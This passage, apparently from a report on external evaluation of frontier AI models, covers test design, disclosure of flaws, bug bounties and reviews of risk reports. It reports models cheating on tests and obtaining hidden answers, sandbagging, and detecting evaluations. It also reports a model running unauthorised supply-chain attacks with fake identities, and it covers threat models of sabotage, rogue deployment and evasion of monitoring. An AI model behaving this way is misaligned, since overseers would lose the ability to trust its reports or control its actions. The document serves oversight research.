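4. Run the tasks. The evaluator repeats each one several times, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. Agents need a sealed environment, since one that gets out can do real harm. Running an older model on the same tasks helps to show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a broken test.
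5. Inspect the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. The evaluator looks for refusals, faulty tools, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test. Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts closely, so UK AISI has released two open-source tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help evaluators decide which parts to examine.
6. Report to the developer. Serious findings should go to the developer immediately and the rest in a draft, so that it can correct mistakes. The developer should answer each point in writing. OpenAI did this after outsiders reviewed its gpt-oss experiments, recording which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.
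7. Fix and retest. The developer changes the model or its safeguards, and the evaluator checks whether the change worked.
8. Decide on the release. Someone with the authority to delay it compares the results with a threshold that the company set in advance. The company can release the model, add safeguards, limit who may use it or wait.

The first step is the easiest one to rush. It is also the hardest to correct later, because once the scores arrive, everyone knows which interpretation would allow the launch.

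### METR and Claude Opus 5.5

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a model Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, was narrow and had a clearly stated scope. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR worked without payment and had API access over 10 business days, half the period the EU Code gives as an example.

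METR used five tasks to test capabilities. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to make the training of a small language model faster. Progress is easy to measure and people have already worked hard on it, so the competition provides a useful human comparison. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes an earlier METR experiment on the speedrun, in which human improvements of roughly 1% had cost an estimated $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing, GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of 1% to 1.5%. Another task used a collection of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning, which matters in research but is much harder to score.

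METR found that Claude Opus 5.5 was a moderate improvement over Claude Fable 5.1, with no sudden jump, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. On long tasks, the model still showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Anthropic used this result cautiously. Its *System Card* (2026), published with the release, concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI. It also says that external testing produced "findings consistent with this determination". That is accurate, but the findings do not confirm the determination, because METR had said that it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and the measures of pace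 were Anthropic's own.

METR didn't assess Claude Opus 5.5's alignment. A reader could easily miss this because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, and in the next sentence praises the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment tests. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

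### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

Three months earlier, METR had tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard metric, the 50% time horizon, and got three very different results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From these, METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A horizon of 11 hours therefore refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the model worked.

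Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case Sol obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts, as METR (2026) reports:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
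|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

No method of scoring attempts in which a model cheats is obviously right. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes probably overstates its ability in ordinary work, where the answers aren't available to find. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, though it seems fairer. It is better to close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run those tasks again, but there may not be time before release. METR suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

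METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not much more capable than competing models. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own numbers, which an outside test is supposed to check.

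METR thought OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too, because Sol misbehaved openly and OpenAI shared incidents from its own monitoring. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in visible misbehaviour could therefore mean either that the developer has fixed the problem or that it has accidentally taught the model to hide it.

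Sol was not an isolated case. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to reach a target over many steps. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and six of ten in May. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in about three of ten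 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions had not confirmed the figures against UK AISI's own report. With only ten attempts each time, chance could easily explain much of the apparent improvement on "The Last Ones", but even three successes are enough to show that the model can complete the simulated attack.

These ranges soon became too easy. UK AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with no planted route to the target, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

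Several conditions made the attack easier. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. So the result doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company. But UK AISI regards the result as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and Astra might achieve more with a larger budget or a skilled human partner.

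Besides testing how well a model can hack when instructed to, evaluators can test whether it will attack without being told to. UK AISI did this before GPT-6 Astra's release by giving the model a security exercise in a simulated environment and watching for attacks on software outside the exercise's scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These were supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people will later build on. While carrying them out, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and argued against accurate security reviews.

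Astra occasionally completed an attack outside the permitted scope even after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. UK AISI made the change because, under the earlier and arguably ambiguous instructions, Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. The model's cyber filters were off throughout, so the figures describe its behaviour without the filters that are meant to block such behaviour in the public product.

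OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in that test and Astra 0%. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

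Both sets of results may be correct. A more capable model can finish attacks that a weaker one would abandon, so Astra could start fewer attacks and still complete more. The scenarios also differed, and UK AISI drew on information from earlier incidents. OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol may be true for ordinary coding work but not in the situations UK AISI created. A developer that had relied only on its own 0% result would have seriously misunderstood the model it released. OpenAI's system card described the outside findings, but Socket points out that the launch announcement left them out.

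### Finding, fixing and retesting

Safeguard tests only improve safety if the developer acts on the results. Outside evaluators look for a way past the protections and record what it let them do, how much effort it took and whether it works repeatedly. The developer then fixes the weakness, and the evaluators retry the original attack and then variations on it. They continue until further attempts would take more resources than a realistic attacker would commit, or until they run out of time. If they run out of time, the test report should say so.

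CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session with the agent. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Some weaknesses in a model are harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software, which have definite causes and which a programmer can confirm are gone. When a model complies with a cleverly worded request it should refuse, the developer may train it to refuse that wording but leave hundreds of similar ones that still work. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that produced attacks able to defeat even the best-defended systems, so blocking only the attacks that testers find is unlikely to be enough.

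Outside evaluators can detect a superficial fix by withholding some of the attacks they find. Suppose they find 20 related attacks and show the developer 15. If all 15 fail after the fix but four of the other five still work, the developer has mostly blocked the examples it saw. The evaluators should then hand over the five they withheld, so that known weaknesses don't remain in the released product.

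The retest should also include harmless requests. A filter can stop every attack by blocking nearly everything, but the developer will soon come under pressure to loosen it. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic accepted that its cyber safeguards would block some legitimate requests in return for a temporarily wider safety margin against attacks, while it worked to reduce the number blocked. If it later narrows that margin, the earlier test results will no longer apply, and someone should repeat the tests.

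### What a clean result allows

Suppose that a repaired safeguard holds in 100 attempts out of 100. The true failure rate could still be about 3%. The formula for missing a rare answer applies here too, with *p* as the failure rate:

chance of no failures in 100 runs = (1 − p)^100

A model with a failure rate of 2.95% has a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without a failure, and a model with a higher rate has a smaller chance. After 100 clean runs, evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives the approximate limit for other tests, so 300 clean runs give a limit of about 1% and 3,000 give 0.1%.

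A limit of 3% might be acceptable for an occasional nuisance, but a popular model can have a million relevant uses, and a failure rate of 2.95% would then mean 29,500 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure per million would require about three million runs without a failure, which is infeasible for tasks that take hours.

The number of relevant uses therefore matters. If one conversation in 10,000 gives the model an opportunity to cause the harm, a million conversations contain 100 opportunities, and the same limit allows about three failures. Three rude answers would do little harm, but three successful attacks on widely used software could be a disaster.

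The calculation also applies to UK AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 completed no out-of-scope attacks. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that would produce their rates of 29.2% and 6.3% is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, almost the same as Sol's observed rate. The results would then be strong evidence that Astra completes such attacks more often than GPT-5.5, but weak evidence that Sol does.

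Even a very large number of test runs can only put an upper bound on the failure rate in situations like those tested. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and they repeat whatever works. If the evaluator never tried the kind of request that defeats a safeguard, ten thousand runs without a failure on other requests would be little evidence that the safeguard will stop an attacker.

### How a test goes wrong

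The most familiar problem is lack of time. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025, the day the model came out. It warned that it had done the work in a relatively short time with only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort to bring out better performance. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave any outside evaluator for the model was "more than two weeks", choosing that answer over "more than three". Readers can often spot a rushed test because the evaluator reused old tasks, made few attempts, or says that results were still improving when the work ended.

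An evaluator with plenty of time can still elicit a model's capabilities poorly if it gives the model too little computing power. UK AISI has shown that raising the usual compute limits changes how capable agents appear, which tasks they can solve and how quickly the field seems to be advancing. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator that stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded failure in at least half of them. A success rate that keeps rising with the budget suggests that the model could do more with a larger one. A report should therefore give results at several budgets, and an evaluator shouldn't call a model incapable while its success rate is still rising.

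A harder problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. It may then behave better than usual or deliberately underperform; researchers call the latter sandbagging. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports evidence of sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed. Agents can also work out where they are being tested, even in a sealed environment. UK AISI put an agent in one and took steps to conceal its location, but the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

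The most obvious sign that a model recognizes a test is a mention of it in the model's reasoning, but this sign can be absent. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, yet could often tell them from real use without saying so. An evaluator that can't interpret its results should be willing to decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo did for Opus 4.6, even though that was less convenient for Anthropic than a clean report.

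A model can recognise that it is being tested but misunderstand what the test measures. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the evaluators were measuring in about 70% of samples, according to Forkast. Test awareness can therefore distort results in any direction, including towards worse behaviour. Astra might have attacked simulated targets partly because it realised that nobody would get hurt. UK AISI calls awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results, but after reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, it thought similar behaviour outside a simulation was possible. Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a more realistic version of the same task. If the behaviour differs, neither result is reassuring about ordinary use.

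The released model may also differ from the one the evaluator tested. Apollo found that an early copy of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. This was a valuable warning to Anthropic, but it could not establish how the released model would behave. OpenAI gave evaluators of o3 both early copies and the final candidates, which is better because early access leaves time for fixes and testing the final candidates shows whether the fixes worked. Readers who see a phrase such as "near-final checkpoint" in a report should ask what changed afterwards. An evaluator who can't repeat the whole test should at least rerun the tasks that produced the worst results. A company that adds a tool or loosens a filter shortly before release should repeat the tests that the change could affect, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

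Finally, a test before public release may come too late, because employees and automated agents may already have used the model inside the company for months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents already in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The problem is visible in a developer's records when a model's first internal use predates its first outside test.

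OpenAI accepts part of this argument. After deciding that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability, it said that models at this level need safeguards during development as well as before deployment, against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. The simplest remedy is to run a first set of outside tests before the company gives a new model broad internal permissions. Later tests would still be necessary, because METR considers it impossible to tell from traditional pre-release testing whether a model has merely become better at evading the company's monitoring. Evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to determine that.

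## Taking findings from researchers the company did not hire

Once a model is public, far more people can look for its flaws than any evaluator could employ. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), they spent over 1,000 hours, about one working week for 25 people, without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that on the day of the release, the security firm 0DIN found that 11 jailbreaks it already knew also worked on Fable 5. Both results can be true because many jailbreaks work only on narrow requests. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such findings, but it also counted fewer working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 (91) than on Opus 4.7 (130).

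Uninvited researchers also try things that a company's chosen testers may not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found after release, including attacks in less widely spoken languages and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's fine-tuning service.

### What an uninvited researcher risks

The most immediate risk is losing access. Researchers can't study a closed model without an account, and the terms of service usually forbid jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. A ban can also stop a researcher's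 other projects that depend on the same model.

A developer might also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over getting around technical protections. It isn't clear how either law applies to a jailbreak, and few academics can afford a lawsuit to settle the question. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, someone who shows that a chatbot encourages delusions may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense.

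These risks affect what researchers choose to study. Longpre and colleagues describe some who picked milder topics or shared serious findings only with close contacts. Others preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack without an account. This evidence is informal, and it may understate the problem because it leaves out people the risks had already deterred.

### Safe harbours

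A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish good-faith research. Safe harbours were already established in computer security, and Longpre and colleagues proposed extending them to research on every kind of harmful model behaviour. As legal protection, the company promises not to sue, waives any terms of service that would forbid the research, and vouches for the researcher if someone else sues. As technical protection, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and lets researchers appeal mistaken suspensions. In return, researchers avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

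The most important question about a safe harbour is who judges whether research was done in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected that Anthropic and Meta reserved this judgement to themselves, which would let a company withdraw its protection after seeing an embarrassing result. Even a well-written safe harbour covers only the company's own civil claims, since a company can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges.

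OpenAI extended its safe harbour to model safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) addressed how outsiders should report flaws.

In January 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt. An adopting company exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. The statement covers any "unintended outcome", so the researcher doesn't have to prove that a flaw concerns security. It applies only to the adopting company's own systems and does not include an appeal against account suspensions.

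In the May 2026 version of its public bug bounty policy, Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith. It also excludes jailbreaks from the policy's scope and asks people to email them to a separate address. A researcher who jailbreaks Claude without an invitation therefore can't be sure that the safe harbour applies.

### What the EU Code requires after release

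The EU Code (Samwald et al.) goes further for a limited group of evaluators. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a released model. The access must cover the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where they exist. Companies must publish their criteria for selecting applicants. A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" is exempt from this measure too.

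Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. Evaluators keep this protection as long as they follow the company's published disclosure procedure and don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. These conditions are much better than leaving the decision to the company alone, because evaluators can check in advance whether they meet them.

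The company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding. That is about six weeks, less than half the usual 90 days. The limit doesn't apply if publication would materially increase the systemic risk, and a company could invoke this exception for almost any serious jailbreak it hadn't managed to fix.

The main gap is that the company chooses which evaluators to accept, and the promise appears to cover only those with access under the measure. A rejected applicant who tests the public version anyway may therefore have no protection. Bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels would help such people, but the Code lists them only as examples of how a company might monitor its model.

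### From a flaw report to publication

Software companies have long handled flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the details then become public. The same stages work for AI models, but each needs some changes:

1. Submission. Anthropic's bounty policy asks for steps that reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration. One demonstration is often enough for software, but a model may comply once and refuse the next nine times. A report on a model should therefore also include the version, the date, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes. Researchers must also check which model answered, since Anthropic sends requests that Fable 5's filters block to Opus 4.8 instead. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected one researcher's public claim about Fable 5 partly because other models had produced some of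 the outputs.
2. Triage. The company confirms the flaw and decides how urgent it is. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days. For software it can then use an established severity score, but AI companies have no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. OpenAI also excludes them from its policy for assigning public reference numbers to vulnerabilities, which makes it harder for outsiders to track them.
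3. Repair. Flaws in a model are harder to remove completely than software bugs, so a deadline should cover the first effective protection rather than a complete fix. The company should tell the researcher what it changed and invite them to try again.
4. Notice to others. A jailbreak may work on rival companies' models as well as on the developer's next one. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar security flaws to other organisations. Its separate programme for jailbreaks has the opposite rule. Participants may not disclose even a resolved jailbreak outside the programme without permission, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Companies can exchange vulnerabilities among themselves, but the person who found one should also be free to warn everyone affected.
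5. Publication. Anthropic's security policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline of its own for giving it. If a flaw has no complete fix, waiting for one could delay publication forever. A sensible compromise is to publish the type of flaw, the affected models, the success rate and the company's response on an agreed date, and to withhold the prompt itself.

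The random behaviour of models causes the most trouble during triage. For its public safety bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts attacks that hijack someone's AI agent only if they work at least 50% of the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes dangerous flaws. If a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks only 1% of the agents that read it, and 100,000 agents visit the page, the attacker controls about 1,000 of them.

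Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other three factors.

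The score can therefore fall without any change to the model. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. The approach is reasonable, but the developer would often compare its model with other tools itself, and it has an interest in finding them just as good. Someone else should check at least the most disputed scores.

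### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic drafted the scale after a disagreement over severity led it to take two of its models offline. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding reached the White House, and on 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it remained unclear when Amazon had first told Anthropic.

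Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic had asked to review the finding, argued that the behaviour was vital to people defending their own software and that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for them. About 100 security professionals signed a letter calling on the government to lift the controls.

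Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, the drawback Moussouris had warned about. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic made the comparison with other models itself, and it had a strong interest in making the finding look minor. But if its results are right, the government restricted a model over an ability that anyone could get from other models. With an agreed severity scale, the company and the government might have established this within days, if both trusted whoever applied it. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

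### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws within a stated scope. OpenAI's began in April 2023 with ordinary software flaws. Fortune (2023) reported 14 accepted flaws soon after the launch, with an average payment of $1,287.50. By March 2026 OpenAI had rewarded 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Payments for jailbreaks are far larger, but the programmes are harder to join:

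| Programme | Who can take part | What it covers | Highest reward for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty, since March 2026 | Public | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account bans | None; jailbreaks excluded |
| OpenAI biology bounty, ongoing since July 2026 | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | $50,000 |
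| Anthropic security bounty | Researchers on HackerOne | Flaws in code and infrastructure | None; jailbreaks excluded |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $35,000 |

In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to find a single prompt that made the model answer five dangerous questions without triggering its moderation, and offered the full $25,000 only to the first person to succeed. Someone who later found a completely different way around the safeguards might have earned nothing, even though OpenAI would need to fix both.

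Paying for universal jailbreaks makes sense because they are the most useful kind to an attacker. But a bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence of safety unless readers know how hard people tried. Anthropic disclosed the hours spent on Fable 5, which helps. A fuller account would add the number and expertise of the participants, the rewards on offer and any partial successes. Participants can't supply these details, since Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss almost anything beyond the programme's existence and their own part in it.

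### Whether open invitations attract abuse

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain the protection of a safe harbour just by claiming to be researchers, because protection depends on what someone did, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. A person who steals data or uses a jailbreak to attack a hospital breaks the rules and loses the protection. The argument is good as far as lawsuits are concerned, and the terms of service were unlikely to deter such a person anyway.

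The reply is less convincing for account suspensions. If a company leaves an account open while the user extracts instructions for growing a dangerous virus, a later review can't take the instructions back. Researchers working on the most dangerous subjects should therefore be vetted beforehand, as they are for both companies' biology bounties.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits, rather than the company, could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse through the access they grant. The University of Michigan already does something similar for researchers who want Meta's social media data. A developer could still choose only friendly partners, so Longpre and colleagues propose that a public research body help select the partners. For research on less dangerous subjects, a quick, independent way to appeal suspensions would probably be enough.

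Open channels also attract poor reports, which AI has made much easier to produce. To deal with this, Anthropic requires researchers in its security bounty to validate every flaw themselves, and it closes AI-written reports that turn out to be false or purely theoretical. Anyone can still submit a report, but they have to prove the flaw is real. The same rule would work equally well for jailbreaks.

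## Checking a developer's own claims about risk

A successful jailbreak proves that one safeguard failed, but it doesn't show how much the failure adds to the chance of a catastrophe. Developers make that judgement in their risk reports. Testers produce new evidence about a model, while reviewers of a risk report assess whether evidence that comes mostly from the company supports the company's conclusion. A good reviewer can find serious faults without testing the model, but anything the company leaves out can mislead the reviewer.

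METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since October 2025. The reviews show how the method works and how much harder it becomes to defend a claim of low risk as models improve.

### Taking an argument apart

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR restated the case before judging it. Anthropic had listed nine ways in which a model might prepare a catastrophe, for example by hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models or distorting decisions inside a major government. It then gave three general reasons to think the risk was low:

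- Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, even when prompted to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Restating the argument makes its weak points easier to find. The first two reasons depend on the model being fairly incompetent, so they will stop holding as models improve, and the conclusion will then depend more on the third. METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence would have changed the conclusion if the results had been different.

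METR then checked the basis for each reason. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of the report, sample data from its alignment tests and a draft review by an internal team whose job is to criticise such work. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that the argument depended on and the company had to confirm. Some of METR's follow-up questions were about things no test of the finished model would reveal, such as how Anthropic knew that its monitoring systems were accurate, whether training might have taught the model to hide its reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

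Accurate evidence can still do little to support a developer's claim. Anthropic cited the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a model that is easy to trick may still be very capable.

A reviewer also has to look for possibilities the company did not consider. METR accepted that low risk on all nine routes would mean low risk of sabotage overall, but it found gaps in the reasoning about those routes. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would gain little by hiding its abilities, since the company would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do damage. METR replied that such a model might want to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned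 reasoning that it would not need to write out in its chain of thought, so Anthropic's tests might miss it. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the sufficiency of its threat modelling as a separate claim, which at least gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

Finally, METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, reserving "critical" for problems likely to change the key conclusion. An early version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, largely because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. METR found no critical problems and agreed that the risk was low.

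METR also reviewed the redactions, which were relatively small and covered matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data. It found them justified after considering whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models.

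### Right conclusions and weak arguments

METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR five passages that the public could not see and, according to METR (2026), answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

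METR mainly doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Evaluation awareness might have distorted the results, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so they might have missed more. METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Weeks of use without incident are evidence about a model's risks, but a company can't have that evidence when it decides whether to release the model. An argument that needs it was probably too weak on the day of the release. The evidence is also weaker for sabotage inside the company than for public use, because a model used internally may have wider permissions and more reason to hide what it is doing.

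Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after METR's criticism. METR therefore published two reviews, one of the version dated 11 February and one of the version it received on 3 March, and recommended that readers use the first. Publishing both reviews is good practice for any reviewer, because if only the final one appears, the public sees an argument that an outsider helped fix and can't tell how sound the company's own reasoning was.

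The clearest failure was in a different document, Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. One section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this, for several reasons:

- Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.
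- Anthropic counted one missing answer as a negative answer. In a sample of ten, for example, that would move the result by ten percentage points.
- The argument considered only full automation. AI could make research much faster, and therefore more dangerous, while people were still doing part of the work.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field of research.

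A flawed argument is worth criticising even when its conclusion is right, because the company will use it again for its next model, and the conclusion may be wrong for that model. For example, if a staff survey could not have detected a dangerous speed-up in February, the same survey would not detect one in August.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the section. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that, even after the changes, the argument relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research, and its report discussed how much AI was speeding up progress.

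### The Frontier Risk Report

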